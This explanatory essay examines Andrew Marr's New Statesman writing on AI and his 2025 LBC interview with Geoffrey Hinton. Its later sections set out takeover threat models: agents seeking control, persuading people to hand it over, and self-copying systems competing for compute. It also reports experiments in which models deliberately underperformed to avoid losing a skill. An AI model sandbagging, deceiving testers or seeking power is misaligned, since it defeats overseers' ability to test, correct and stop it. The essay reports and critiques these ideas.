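# Andrew Marr's New Statesman columns on AI as an existential and civilisational risk

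## Andrew Marr, the New Statesman and the AI warnings of 2023

Andrew Marr is a British political journalist. He is editor at large of the New Statesman, a left-leaning weekly magazine of politics and culture founded in 1913, and presents *Tonight with Andrew Marr* on the talk-radio station LBC. He was writing the magazine's weekly political column in 2023, when some of the scientists behind modern artificial intelligence began to warn publicly that it might end human life. The New Statesman covered those warnings extensively, but other writers wrote its long articles about them. The best evidence of Marr's own views is a column under his byline. His interviews are weaker evidence because his guests' answers show what the guests believed. This matters most for his 2025 interview with Geoffrey Hinton, the computer scientist who did most to make the warnings famous.

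### From the BBC to the New Statesman

Marr built his career covering the British parliament and government. He began at the Scotsman, rose to edit the Independent, and in 2000 became the BBC's political editor, its senior reporter on national politics. Five years later he moved to the BBC's Sunday morning political interview programme, soon renamed *The Andrew Marr Show*, and presented it until the end of 2021. For years he also presented *Start the Week*, a Radio 4 discussion programme. He told the journalism trade publication Press Gazette in early 2022 that he was usually reading three books for it at a time. For the Sunday interviews, he and his researchers worked out how a minister would probably answer each question and had the next question ready.

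BBC impartiality rules kept his opinions out of all this. He left, as he put it, to get his own voice back, and on 1 December 2021 the New Statesman (2021) announced that he would join in February as chief political commentator, with a weekly column on political affairs. His first cover story, "Why Boris Johnson is beyond saving", attacked a sitting prime minister, which he could not have done at the BBC. It led to a columnist of the year award from the British Society of Magazine Editors, according to Denes (2023), in *Andrew Marr and Jackie Ashley on 110 years of the New Statesman*. He still described himself to Press Gazette as "a fairly centrist social democrat".

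The radio programme started a few weeks after the column. LBC announced in *Tonight with Andrew Marr* (2022) that it would be an hour of politics at 6pm from Monday to Thursday, beginning on 7 March. Marr still had the slot in May 2026, when the station planned an extra hour for the day after that month's elections, according to RadioToday's *Global sets out plans for 2026 election coverage*. He was previously the New Statesman's political editor, a post that Ailbhe Rea took up in late 2025, as Roush (2025) reported in *Rea departs Bloomberg to become New Statesman political editor*. In June 2026, the magazine's *Andrew Marr* page listed him as editor at large.

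Marr has never been a technology reporter. In a New Statesman diary from his first weeks there, he wrote that journalists should "give readers a more convincing map of the way power is working". He told Denes in April 2023 that he spent the weekend thinking about a theme and calling contacts or meeting them for coffee, wrote a draft on Monday, then discarded it and wrote another on Tuesday, for an issue that came out on Thursday. His column therefore follows the political week. His articles in the early summer of 2026 were nearly all about the fall of Keir Starmer, though they included an appreciation of the painter David Hockney. When he did write about a technology, in Marr (2026), *Did the iPhone destroy British politics?*, he focused on its effect on Westminster. Readers can reasonably expect him to notice when the question of whether a machine could outwit its makers reaches ministers,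 but he is not the right source for a technical judgement on it.

### Extinction, breakdown and nearer harms

The warnings of 2023 mixed several dangers together. **Existential risk** is the risk of human extinction, or of a disaster from which humanity could never recover. **Civilisational risk** is the risk that people survive but institutions, work, shared truth or self-government break down or change beyond recognition.

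Someone could use AI to forge a recording of a candidate confessing to a crime and release it the night before an election. The candidate would call it a fake, and at the next election another candidate could say the same about a real recording. After a few rounds of this, voters would believe only the evidence that suits them, losers would refuse to accept results, and the courts would have no evidence that both sides trust. The country would have lost its ability to govern itself by voting, which is a civilisational harm, but its citizens or their children could still build a working system again. The breakdown would become an existential matter only if it spread everywhere and nobody could ever undo it. This kind of forgery is already possible. Will Dunn (2026) writes in *The silent coup* that in early 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, played the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, a convincing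 fake voice.

**Superintelligence** means an AI system that outperforms people at almost every mental task. In *The human era is ending*, the philosopher John Gray (2023) traces the idea to a 1965 paper by I.J. Good, a mathematician who had broken codes at Bletchley Park. Good imagined a machine that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could do the same. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". In 1965 he thought human survival depended on building the first of these machines soon. By 1998 he suspected that "survival" should read "extinction", because international competition would stop anyone from holding back.

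Good had come to fear **loss of control**, a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their wishes. The system need not hate humans for this to happen. On Gray's reading of Good, machines that improve themselves would also rewrite their own programming, weakening the rules meant to keep them friendly. Loss of control and superintelligence are separate conditions, though people often mention them together. People could lose the ability to correct a system well short of superintelligence if it had spread widely enough. A superintelligence that obeyed a dozen owners would still be under control in this sense, though it could be a civilisational disaster for everybody else.

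**Nearer harms** are the damage that AI does now or could do within a few years, such as lost jobs, disinformation, cyberattacks and the concentration of power in a few companies. Michael Luck, who directed the King's Institute for Artificial Intelligence in London, thought these deserved more attention than extinction. He told the New Statesman in 2023 that there were "many more immediate concerns around bias and ethics", since systems trained on skewed data already influenced who got a job interview or a loan. Nearer harms and civilisational risks can overlap, because the first term describes timing and the second describes scale. For example, a forged recording is a nearer harm, but enough of them might destroy an electoral system.

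Writers do not always keep to these meanings. Gray calls AI an "existential challenge" partly because conscious machines would be a "metaphysical shock" to people who believe that consciousness makes their species uniquely valuable. That may be true, but it concerns how humans see themselves, and they could survive the shock. A count of the word "existential" in the magazine would include both senses.

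### From the pause letter to Bletchley Park

The public argument began when OpenAI launched ChatGPT, a chatbot that answers questions in fluent prose, in November 2022. It had 100 million users within two months. In March 2023 the company released GPT-4, a stronger model.

The first of the year's big warnings followed within days. *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter dated 22 March from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It compared AI with other potentially catastrophic technologies on which society had "hit pause". By 29 March more than 1,100 people had signed, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Kahn (2023) reported in Fortune. Thousands more followed. Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, first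 on the institute's list of prominent signatories, was an authority on how such systems behave and had shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for work on the neural networks that modern AI runs on. Another signatory, Emad Mostaque, ran the AI developer Stability AI, so the proposal had at least some support within the industry, but no leading laboratory stopped.

Hinton, who had shared the 2018 award with Bengio, did not sign the letter. The second event of the year was his departure from Google, where he had worked for a decade. The New Statesman's cover story that June has him resigning on 31 March, while Gray puts it in May, most likely because the news broke on 1 May in an interview with the New York Times. Hinton said he had left so that he could speak freely about the dangers. For newspapers this was a better story than the letter, because a petition with Musk's name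 on it was easier to dismiss as a rival's manoeuvre than a 75-year-old scientist's decision to give up his post to warn about his own life's work.

Sunak met Altman and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, in Downing Street on 24 May. His government also committed £100m to a taskforce on AI safety. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement calling for the world to treat "the risk of extinction from AI" as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio signed it, as did Altman, Hassabis and Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic.

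The March letter made a demand, with a deadline, that would have made the laboratories lose money and position. The May statement, which is easily confused with it, proposed no measure, so the heads of the three companies could sign it while their engineers went on building. The statement is good evidence that people at the top of the industry took extinction seriously enough to say so in public, but not that they agreed on a remedy. It also did not represent the views of the whole field. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, who had shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign and thought the fear misplaced.

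On 1 and 2 November, Sunak took the subject to an international summit at Bletchley Park, where Good and Alan Turing had worked on German ciphers. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". It committed them to further talks and shared research, but not to a pause. Some in the industry disliked even this much emphasis on danger. A former official told Dunn that Nick Clegg, a former deputy prime minister who was by then Meta's chief lobbyist, had complained that the government was "putting people off AI". Dunn's own explanation for the summit is that Google had bought DeepMind in 2014, Britain had no leading model of its own, and calling meetings was the main role left to it.

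The official mood changed within a year or so. Hassabis, who had briefed Sunak in 2023 on whether AI posed an existential threat, spoke to Starmer's new cabinet in November 2024 and presented AI as a way to increase growth and make the state work faster. Simon Case, then the head of the civil service, remembered "real enthusiasm" among ministers who had just discovered how hard governing was. Marr would spend most of the next two years writing about this government.

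### The magazine's other writers on AI

The New Statesman's best-known article on the warnings was Harry Lambert's long profile of Hinton, set against the views of Bengio and LeCun. It appeared in the issue of 21 June 2023 under the cover line "The AI wars", and Lambert also read it aloud for the magazine's podcast as *A warning from the godfathers of AI*. Lambert, not Marr, met Hinton for this profile, and Marr interviewed Hinton two years later.

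Lambert visited Hinton at home in north London on 30 May, the day of the one-sentence statement, and spoke to Bengio on 12 June. He drew on Twitter posts for LeCun's views. Hinton and LeCun disagreed about whether machines might take control, which Hinton feared and LeCun thought very unlikely and fairly easy to prevent. Bengio is perhaps the most useful witness of the three, since he had held both positions. In a 2017 talk he told his audience to "set aside your fears" about AI. When Lambert pointed out that this sounded like LeCun, Bengio agreed, and said that ChatGPT had changed his mind because he had not expected a machine to pass for human in conversation for decades.

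Lambert also questioned the warnings he reported. He suggested to Hinton that the scientist was attributing motives to AI models that nobody knew they had, and he included sceptics besides LeCun. David Barber, who directed the Centre for Artificial Intelligence at University College London, told him that people do not give these systems the agency they would need to carry out such threats. Roger Grosse, a colleague of Hinton's at the University of Toronto, disagreed and thought the burden of proof had shifted to those who called the systems safe.

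In his essay of 12 August 2023, Gray sees no prospect of anyone halting or steering AI, and thinks people might outlast it but lose much of what makes a life human. In a special report of 9 April 2026, Dunn draws on dozens of interviews to argue that British officials and politicians are handing an unknown amount of political power to software built mainly overseas. The report sets aside whether machines will become sentient. Like Marr, Dunn writes about who really holds power in Westminster.

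## What Marr has written about AI in the New Statesman

Marr's known writing on AI in the New Statesman consists of six articles under his byline, published between July 2023 and July 2026. None of them is mainly about AI. It takes up much of an interview with Tony Blair and is central to the argument of one column about left-wing populism. In the other four it is a supporting point or a passing remark. There is no known signed article by him on Sunak's summit at Bletchley Park, on the AI plan that Starmer's government published in January 2025, or on Mythos, the Anthropic model that prompted apocalyptic warnings in 2026.

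### Blair's AI revolution

For *Tony Blair* (2023), in the issue of 26 July, Marr interviewed the former prime minister shortly before Blair shared a stage with Starmer at a London conference. Five weeks earlier, in *Is AI a danger to humanity or our salvation?*, Lambert (2023) had quoted Hinton telling a Cambridge audience that he had "decided to shout fire".

Blair presented AI as good news. He argued that Britain was already taxing and borrowing heavily, so Labour would have to give voters hope by promising better public services through AI rather than more spending. His examples were digital health records, school files with teachers' assessments as well as test results, DNA-based policing, and a digital identity system to catch fraudsters and people with no right to be in the country.

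Marr was uneasy, writing that Blair went further "in ways that many will find disturbing", and he raised the trade-offs with Blair. Both were concerned about intrusion by the state or by anyone else who obtained its files. Blair agreed that protecting citizens against abuse would be the central question, but did not name a specific safeguard.

Marr also told Blair that climate change was a bigger issue than AI, and asked in print whether closeness to the technology companies carried "the danger of overstating the virtue" of what they sell. The remark about climate change is the closest he comes in the six articles to ranking AI against another global danger. It may not reflect his own view, because interviewers argue positions to draw people out. Blair had been describing AI as a way to run the country better, so Marr was comparing political priorities rather than threats to human survival.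 Still, anyone Hinton had persuaded that summer had an obvious reason to ask Blair whether people could keep such systems under control, and the published interview does not include that question.

### Cheap fakes and the men who own the platforms

The next known article, *Far-right memes are poisoning British politics* (16 July 2025), came two years after the interview. Marr described short videos designed to enrage people. In one, a black man harasses a white woman on a train until a white man punches him. In another, a softly spoken imam explains that Muslims must take over the West. The think tank British Future had just described the country as a "powder keg", and Grok, the chatbot on Elon Musk's platform X, had recently praised Hitler.

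Marr argues in this column that AI makes fabricated videos cheaper to produce. James Ball, who has written a book about online conspiracy theories, reminded him that the makers of many early videos had hired actors and even aircraft interiors. AI removes that expense. Marr wrote that it "allows amateurs to craft realistic narratives almost from scratch", and he expected the software to become easy enough for anyone to use. A forger who once needed a crew could then make one version of a story for Leicester and another for Barcelona in an afternoon.

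Marr feared for democracy, writing of "some kind of communal or race war" and saying that on bad days it felt like "the end times for civil democracy". This is a civilisational risk rather than an existential one. He uses no darker language about an AI-related danger in any of the six articles.

He then asked whether he was being "overwrought", since most people are probably watching cat videos and a walk through friendly streets cures a good deal of online anger. He answered that printing brought Europe Luther's theses and eventually the Thirty Years' War, that early news-sheets inflamed the English Civil War, and that radio made fascism possible. These examples are weaker than they look, because a century passed between Luther's theses and the Thirty Years' War, and plenty of countries with radio did not turn fascist. For the present day, he mostly just asserted that an hour of this propaganda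 leaves a viewer "subtly different", and he conceded that the videos work on fears people already have. He gives good reason to think AI makes propaganda cheaper, but much less evidence of how many minds it changes.

Marr thought it too easy to blame Russia. He named Musk and the investor Peter Thiel, along with Curtis Yarvin, a blogger who has influenced both men and thinks democracy has failed. He treated Grok's outburst as part of Musk's campaign for political influence. A safety researcher might have cared more that a company could not reliably control what its own model wrote.

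He also thought it odd that ministers had embraced AI as the answer to most of their problems while it was disrupting the state they ran. He saw almost no chance of effective British action against misinformation, because nobody in government dared to confront Donald Trump and the technology owners Trump protects. He instead proposed what he called "lesser responses", none of which would make forged videos harder to produce or easier to detect. He would scrap the contempt of court rules, which restrict what people can publish about live cases, so that nobody could claim the authorities were hiding the truth. He wanted politicians to learn to make memes, answer lies and talk frankly about migration, and he wanted everyone to put down their phones.

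### Job losses and the left

Marr made his fullest argument about AI after the Greens won the Gorton and Denton by-election and overtook Labour in the polls. In *Left populism is here to stay* (5 March 2026), he explained the result with "a homeopathic dose of Marxism", arguing that big economic changes cause big political ones and that radicals prosper when large groups of people feel they have nothing left to lose. He wrote that factory closures and the collapse of the communities around them had created this feeling and helped the populist right. Younger voters, in his account, now felt the same way because they could not afford homes, carried punishing student loans and were going to lose their careers to "a giant wave of job destruction by AI".

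Marr cited Amodei's statement that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. Dex Hunter-Torricke, a Treasury board member who once held senior jobs at SpaceX, Meta and DeepMind, told Marr that politicians were unprepared for what was coming. Marr also wrote that, according to the International Monetary Fund, 60 per cent of jobs in advanced economies "are likely to go within the next few years". This looks like a mistake, because the IMF's well-known estimate, from January 2024, was that AI would affect about 60 per cent of jobs in those economies, and that roughly half of the affected jobs might benefit.

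Marr considered whether the forecasts were "self-interest hype". AI companies have raised enormous sums, and according to Hinton they can recoup the money only by replacing workers elsewhere, so talk of job losses reassures their investors. Marr added that people make progress partly by exaggerating the dangers just ahead of them. But Hinton's point is also a reason to believe the forecasts, since a company that has to replace workers to survive will try hard to do it.

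Marr decided the warnings were probably right, because so many insiders, former insiders and analysts agreed and because new graduates were already getting far fewer job offers. He called the graduate evidence the most important, though much of it was what he had heard from colleges and universities. Employers can also cut graduate recruitment for reasons unrelated to AI, and Marr accepted some of these less than three months later, when he said there was a strong argument that higher national insurance, the minimum wage and new workers' rights had together done real harm to employment.

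By Marr's own account, most of the job losses were still to come, so they can hardly have caused a by-election result that had already happened. Housing and student debt are more likely causes. Young people might still have voted on the job losses they expected from AI, but Marr offered no polling to show that they had.

Marr's remedies were mostly economic. He wanted a much faster housing programme, a shift of tax and benefits away from older voters, and "eventually, some kind of minimum basic income", a regular state payment that people would get whether or not they had work. To fund it, European countries would jointly demand more tax from technology companies in return for access to their markets. They would act together because a company that might give up one country's customers to avoid a tax could hardly give up a whole continent's. Marr admitted that the politics would be "extremely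 difficult" and had little hope that the government would listen. The plan would not slow AI development or change how companies build AI.

In the same column he wrote that the United States was also pressing the government to change its energy policy, and was threatening to cut Britain out of the boom in AI and data centres if it refused. He returned to this on 27 May, when Blair published an essay on Labour's future. Marr (2026), in *Tony Blair's intervention could spark a Labour civil war*, set out the American case that net zero makes British electricity too expensive for data centres and so will make the country miss the next industrial revolution. He replied that abandoning wind and solar power would not make energy cheaper in the near future, and that Britain needed more storage and refining capacity. The column mentions AI only in passing. Marr described Blair's outlook as "AI-focused,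 Atlanticist, big-business, monied", and the only harm he associated with AI was the risk of missing out on it.

### Phones and falling prime ministers

Marr published the diary column "Did the iPhone destroy British politics?" on 24 June, after Starmer's resignation. He began with the number of prime ministers Britain had had since the iPhone appeared, which he attributed partly to the meeting of "attack-dog social media with open and easily influenced parliaments". Parliament's openness to influence matters because British MPs can replace a prime minister without a general election. If MPs read abuse of their leader and themselves on their phones all day, they may panic sooner than their predecessors did. A large majority does not protect a prime minister from this, because the MPs who panic are part of that majority.

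The dates do not fit the phone theory very well. The iPhone went on sale in June 2007, in the week that Blair left office, and for the next nine years Britain had only two prime ministers, Gordon Brown and David Cameron. The rapid turnover began after the Brexit referendum. GZERO Media (2026) reported that Andy Burnham, on entering Downing Street in July 2026, called himself "the seventh prime minister since 2016", a count that includes Cameron. The phone theory could still be right, because few Britons had a smartphone in 2007 and most had one by 2016. But that means smartphones and Brexit began to affect politics at about the same time, and the British dates alone cannot separate their effects.

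Germans and the Dutch bought the same phones, yet Angela Merkel governed until 2021 and Mark Rutte until 2024. Australia had no Brexit but still changed prime minister five times between 2010 and 2018, mostly because MPs turned on their own leaders. These comparisons offer some evidence that the openness of a parliament matters at least as much as phones do.

Most of these prime ministers also fell for more direct reasons. Cameron lost a referendum, Theresa May could not get her Brexit deal through the Commons, Liz Truss alarmed bond investors, and Sunak lost an election. Earlier that month, Marr had attributed Starmer's difficulties to his character in a New Statesman article headlined "Keir Starmer has a people problem". Social media was only one of the possible causes discussed on the Hansard Society's podcast, along with voters' unrealistic expectations, nervous parliamentary parties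 and weak growth.

The best evidence of the phone's influence comes from MPs. In *How smartphones broke British politics*, Cooper (2026) quoted the Labour MP Clive Lewis, who said of his phone, "I hate it, I hate it with a passion", and an opposition MP who felt the same. Their complaints show that the phone makes the job more miserable, but not that it has made anyone vote to remove a leader. Marr claimed only that social media was part of the story, which is plausible, but his headline makes a stronger claim than the evidence supports.

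Marr discussed AI separately in the same diary, under the heading "Elon's pipe dream". He returned to jobs and basic income, and expected a "technology rejection uprising". In March he had thought anger about work was increasing support for the Greens, and by June he thought people might also turn against the technology.

His next diary, in the issue of 29 July, barely mentions AI. Marr (2026), in *The Prime Minister against the mainstream media*, complained about tourists in Paris who photograph a Matisse without looking at it. "Forget AI spectacles", he wrote, because phones already put a barrier between people and what they claim to love. He also worried that Burnham was avoiding interviews and reaching voters through his own online films. A year earlier, Marr had urged politicians to do much the same. Now that a prime minister was doing it well, Marr wondered what political journalists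 were for, and admitted to "a personal edge" in his coverage.

Marr's only discussion of the end of civilisation is in the same diary, and it is about nuclear war. He had been reading *85 Seconds to Midnight*, in which the physicist Carlo Rovelli argues that countries arm themselves out of an irrational fear of one another and so bring catastrophe closer. Marr doubted that fear of Putin was irrational, but expected the argument to "rattle around" his head "all summer". The book's title refers to the Doomsday Clock, which the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists sets each year to show how near it thinks the world is to disaster. Marr called it a nuclear war clock, although the Bulletin also considers climate change and AI when setting it.

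### Articles without a byline

Readers could easily credit Marr with more than this, because the New Statesman's page of AI articles from 2023 shows one-line summaries without authors. The Blair interview is listed there too, but it is certainly Marr's, since both the article and a New Statesman (2023) list of interviews carry his name.

Two summaries on the 2026 version of the New Statesman page are harder to attribute. One reads "We should expect some kind of popular anti-tech revolt". This is close to the uprising in Marr's June diary, so he may have written it. But the diary ran with a different summary, about Steve Jobs, and the idea was not his alone, since the next entry on the page describes a "techlash" among the young. The other summary calls for international cooperation because OpenAI's software was attacking other platforms. Nothing on the page connects it to Marr. If he wrote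 it, this account of his views would change considerably, because he never proposes an international agreement on AI safety in his signed articles.

### Extinction, breakdown and jobs

In the six articles, Marr neither treats extinction by AI as a live possibility nor rejects it, and he does not discuss superintelligence or loss of control. This is clearest in how he cites Hinton and Amodei, who both signed the 2023 statement on extinction. Hinton had also told Marr on LBC that AI could one day take over the world, as Heren reported in *'Godfather of AI' warns 'alien superintelligence' could replace humans*. In the March column, Marr cited Hinton on how AI companies will recover their investment and Amodei on office jobs. He knew about the larger warning but did not use it, which may only mean that it had no place in a column about a by-election.

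Social and political breakdown worries him more. In 2025 he feared that forged videos would help destroy trust in democracy, and in 2026 that unemployed graduates would behave like the revolutionaries of 1848 and 1917. His predictions are milder than his comparisons. In the March column he also wrote that "traditional politics is not over", and he forecast a hung parliament, which Britain has survived before, followed by an unhappy coalition, with some nastier communal conflict along the way.

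Of the nearer-term harms, Marr gives the most space to jobs, in the March column and again in June. Disinformation comes next, though only the 2025 column covers it at length. Privacy comes up in the Blair interview but not afterwards, and cyberattacks do not come up at all.

Marr writes about the power of the technology companies in most of the articles, but his complaint about it changes. In 2023 he suspected the companies of overselling their products. By 2025 he saw some of their owners as enemies of liberal democracy, and in 2026 he mainly wanted them to pay more tax. He has shown much less interest in regulating the technology itself. In 2025 he called the existing rules to protect children useful but outdated, and the remedies he has proposed since then do not include safety tests, licences or a pause for AI models.

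## Marr's 2025 interview with Geoffrey Hinton

On his LBC radio programme on 30 January 2025, Marr interviewed Hinton, who had won the 2024 Nobel Prize in physics. Because this was a broadcast interview rather than a column, it shows which warnings Marr aired and how he asked about them, but not what he believed.

According to the programme listing, LBC's *Tonight with Andrew Marr 30/01* (2025), Hinton shared the hour with the minister for border security, the anti-slavery commissioner and a Vietnam veteran who writes films. LBC advertised a discussion of "the nightmarish scenario of machines taking over" in the podcast version, *Andrew Marr speaks with 'Godfather of AI'*. That week's technology news was about DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot that seemed to match ChatGPT while using less computing power. Hinton began with DeepSeek, according to Université Paris 1's *‘Godfather of AI’ predicts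 it will take over the world* (2025), a teaching exercise built around ChatGPT's summary of the transcript. He said DeepSeek's final training run cost about $5.7m, compared with something closer to $100m for OpenAI's systems. If powerful systems become that cheap, more people can build them, and some will be careless.

Written accounts of the interview consist almost entirely of Hinton's answers. Mindplex's *AI could be already conscious, says Geoffrey Hinton* (2025) quotes Marr asking whether consciousness had "perhaps already arrived inside AI". The question was more an invitation to talk than a challenge. None of the accounts shows Marr disputing any step in Hinton's argument, but he may well have done so, since reporters often leave out an interviewer's objections.

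### From cleverer machines to a takeover

Hinton started from the observation that less intelligent things rarely control much more intelligent ones. He had said almost the same to the New Yorker in 2015, when he thought machines would not match the brain until at least 2070. By 2023 he thought they would match it far sooner.

LeCun has replied that even among humans the cleverest do not dominate the rest. That is true, and ministers routinely direct scientists who are cleverer than they are. But the difference in intelligence between a minister and a scientist is tiny compared with the one Hinton has in mind, and the scientist depends on the job for a salary. A better counterexample, which Hinton himself has used, is a baby, who controls its parents by crying. This works because evolution has made the parents care. So people might keep control of a cleverer machine, or at least survive losing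 control, if they could make it care about them as parents do about a baby.

Hinton worries that AI agents, which carry out tasks instead of only answering questions, will tend to seek control because it helps with almost any job. Heren's report for LBC leaves out this reasoning, but the summary from Université Paris 1 includes it. An agent would break a job into smaller aims, just as someone who wants to fly abroad first aims to get to the airport, though nobody told them to. An agent that runs a company's purchasing would do the job faster with access to the bank account, and more reliably if nobody could interrupt it.

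This argument is the strongest part of his case because it doesn't assume that the AI is malicious. But it does not show that every agent would seek unlimited control. An agent needs very little control to book a flight, and trying to take over the airline would make the task harder. The argument works better for open-ended goals, such as increasing a company's profits, where more control nearly always helps.

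Hinton then explained how such a system might get power without force. He compared people to three-year-olds, who would give an adult control in exchange for a week of free candy. People with authority over bank accounts or weapons might similarly hand it to a machine that persuaded them to. But adults can prepare for a manipulator in ways that small children cannot, for example by requiring several people to approve any transfer of power. The comparison also depends on the machine being as far ahead of adults as adults are of toddlers, which sceptics dispute.

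Hinton had given a better answer in Lambert's 2023 New Statesman profile. When Lambert asked whether people could switch off a machine that threatened them, Hinton said they would be "completely dependent on it by then". A hospital that had let AI run its records, prescriptions and rotas for ten years might be unable to turn it off without patients dying, even if the staff had not been fooled and could see exactly what it was doing wrong.

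### Copies that compete

In the next part of Hinton's argument, as Heren reported it, superintelligences realise that more computing power makes them smarter, and one of them has "a slight desire to have more copies of itself". Suppose a hundred systems share the world's data centres and one uses spare capacity to copy itself. The copies share this tendency and copy themselves too, until most of the running systems are its descendants. When capacity runs short, the copies that take computers from others multiply faster than those that wait. Hinton expected this to produce "all the nasty properties that people have", such as intense loyalty to the group, a desire for strong leaders and a willingness to kill outsiders. He traced these to human ancestors who lived in small warring bands.

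As Hinton told it, the scenario does need a starting desire, and designers could try to leave it out. But one failure anywhere might be enough, and a malicious designer could put the desire in. A system might also copy itself without wanting to, because two copies would finish a job sooner. *Geoffrey Hinton's Warning*, a commentary on Substack, goes too far in arguing that designers might suppress an instinct but could not remove a conclusion that the system had reached by reasoning. Most accountants can work out that embezzlement would make them richer, but they do not steal, because they care about other things or expect to get caught. Designers could aim for something similar in a machine, though they might not succeed.

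The bigger weakness is that a copy needs a computer to run on, and people own the computers. A system would have to get past those owners before this kind of competition could begin, so the scenario describes how a loss of control might get worse more than how it would start. Researchers can at least test models for the ability to replicate themselves. The AI Security Institute, the British government body that evaluates the most capable models, does this with simplified tasks, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

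It is also unclear whether competition would favour aggression. Exact copies share the same aims, so they have less to fight about than chimpanzees do, and the loyalty on Hinton's list is a form of cooperation. In December 2025, Millidge asked in *Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop* how human values might survive among many competing AIs. A critic quoted in *When does competition lead to recognisable values* doubted that such competition would produce affection, friendship and love. Nobody has watched superintelligences compete, so both sides are guessing. People could lose out either way, because even peaceful machines might compete with them for land and electricity.

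### LeCun's reply

In an April 2023 tweet, nearly two years before the LBC interview, LeCun called an AI takeover "very, very low-probability and preventable rather easily". He was answering Hinton's general warning.

One of LeCun's reasons was that AI was still "missing something big", since babies and animals understand how the world works and AI does not. Hinton told Lambert that ChatGPT does understand what it says, at least in part. He also rejected the idea that understanding requires acting on the world, calling it "awfully tough on astrophysicists", who cannot act on black holes. LeCun's forecasts have since made his objection less reassuring. Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* reports that he is optimistic that human-level AI could arrive within five to ten years, though probably through designs other than today's language models.

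He also thinks the wish to dominate is a human trait that machines need not share. Hinton answers this fairly well with his point about smaller aims. In Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?*, he argues that AI systems will naturally come to seek power and self-preservation as a means to other goals, so nobody has to give them a drive to dominate.

LeCun proposes building AI systems that pursue set objectives within built-in guardrails, and he compares their safety to that of aircraft. But engineers made flying safe partly by studying crashes, and an AI takeover might not leave anyone able to study it. AI models may also behave differently when they are being tested, which aircraft do not. Hinton told Marr that models under training will "pretend not to be as smart as they are". He was probably thinking of experiments from December 2024, in which some models deliberately got arithmetic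 answers wrong after researchers let them discover that a high score would lead to the removal of their arithmetic skill. The researchers had set up this conflict, so the result shows that models can do this, but not that they do it often. It is still a problem for LeCun's plan, because engineers need reliable tests to know whether a guardrail works.

In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer argues that people would struggle to give sensible instructions even to an obedient superintelligence. Ants that could command humans would presumably ask for sugar, and would not know to ask for anything that only humans understand.

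LeCun is more convincing than Hinton about copying, but his phrase "preventable rather easily" is hard to defend when nobody has demonstrated an easy method. Hinton's pessimism also rests on judgement rather than calculation. Digital Watch gives his estimate as a 20 per cent chance of catastrophic harm to humanity within 20 years, and he admitted to Lambert that he was "not confident about any of these conclusions". He recommended to Marr that "a lot of resources" go into research on keeping AI safe. According to the Paris summary, he also wanted governments to make the big companies pay for much of that research.

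### Whether AI is already conscious

Hinton answered Marr's question about consciousness with "yes, I do", and said that "we're now creating beings". He asked listeners to imagine replacing one of their brain cells with a tiny device that did exactly the same job. They would still be conscious. In the usual version of this thought experiment, the replacement continues cell by cell until the whole brain is artificial, with no obvious point at which consciousness would stop.

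At most, this shows that a machine could be conscious. Chatbots weren't made by copying a brain one cell at a time, so it doesn't show that they are conscious. *Why Hinton is wrong on his arguments*, another Substack commentary, objects that an artificial part can do the work of a biological one without having the same biological or mental properties.

Hinton has not retreated from this view, and in June 2026 he offered a different argument for it in Big Technology's *Nobel Prize Winner Geoffrey Hinton on AI*. He said that researchers describe chatbots as "aware" of being tested, and that in ordinary speech "aware" means conscious. Critics replied that a model can recognise a test without experiencing anything. Big Technology called Hinton "very much an outlier" on this, both in his field and among the public.

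Hinton's warning about a takeover does not depend on AI being conscious. A system has to plan and act to gain control, but it does not have to feel anything, just as a chess program can trap a queen without feeling anything. Hinton told Lambert in 2023 that the issue was capability, not sentience. The investor Marc Andreessen argued that year that AI "doesn't want to kill you, because it's not alive", and compared it to a toaster. That is a reasonable reply to anyone who fears that machines will hate people, but Hinton's argument does not assume that they will. Heren wrote in one sentence that AIs had developed consciousness and could one day take over the world, and a reader could easily take the first claim as the reason for the second.

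### Nearer harms and benefits

Hinton also told Marr that criminals could use AI to corrupt elections and carry out terrorist and cyber attacks. The Paris summary adds bioterrorism and job losses. He expected AI to replace clerical work and other "mundane intelligence", and feared that the rich would take most of the gains. But he thought the short-term effect on healthcare and education could be "wonderful", with better diagnosis and more personal services.

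Criminal use of AI needs different remedies from an AI takeover. Solving the control problem would not stop a terrorist, who would want an AI that did exactly what its user wanted. The benefits of AI are more closely tied to the danger of a takeover, because the better a system is at running a clinic, the more the clinic will depend on it.

Heren's report for LBC gave by far the most prominence to an AI takeover, which was the subject of the headline and the opening paragraphs. The benefits of AI and its use by criminals got two short paragraphs near the end. Heren mentioned that some people in AI think Hinton is too pessimistic, but quoted none of them. The report also left out job losses, the subject on which Marr later cited Hinton in a column.

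### Burnham's warning to MPs

Hinton told Marr that "we don't understand how to make it safe". The British government came close to agreeing on 30 November 2026, when Prime Minister Andy Burnham told the Liaison Committee of senior MPs that the world was nearing a "dangerous tipping point". In the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he explained that AI was advancing towards systems that could build themselves without human control, the process Good described in 1965.

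Burnham was relying on a letter of 29 November from two directors of the AI Security Institute, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell. They wrote that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that there is "no reliable evidence" they will be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). They believed, though they were "highly uncertain", that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. They added that AI companies were already using AI to build their next models. According to Self's *Burnham* (2026), they also warned that clear evidence of a sharp acceleration might come only after it had begun.

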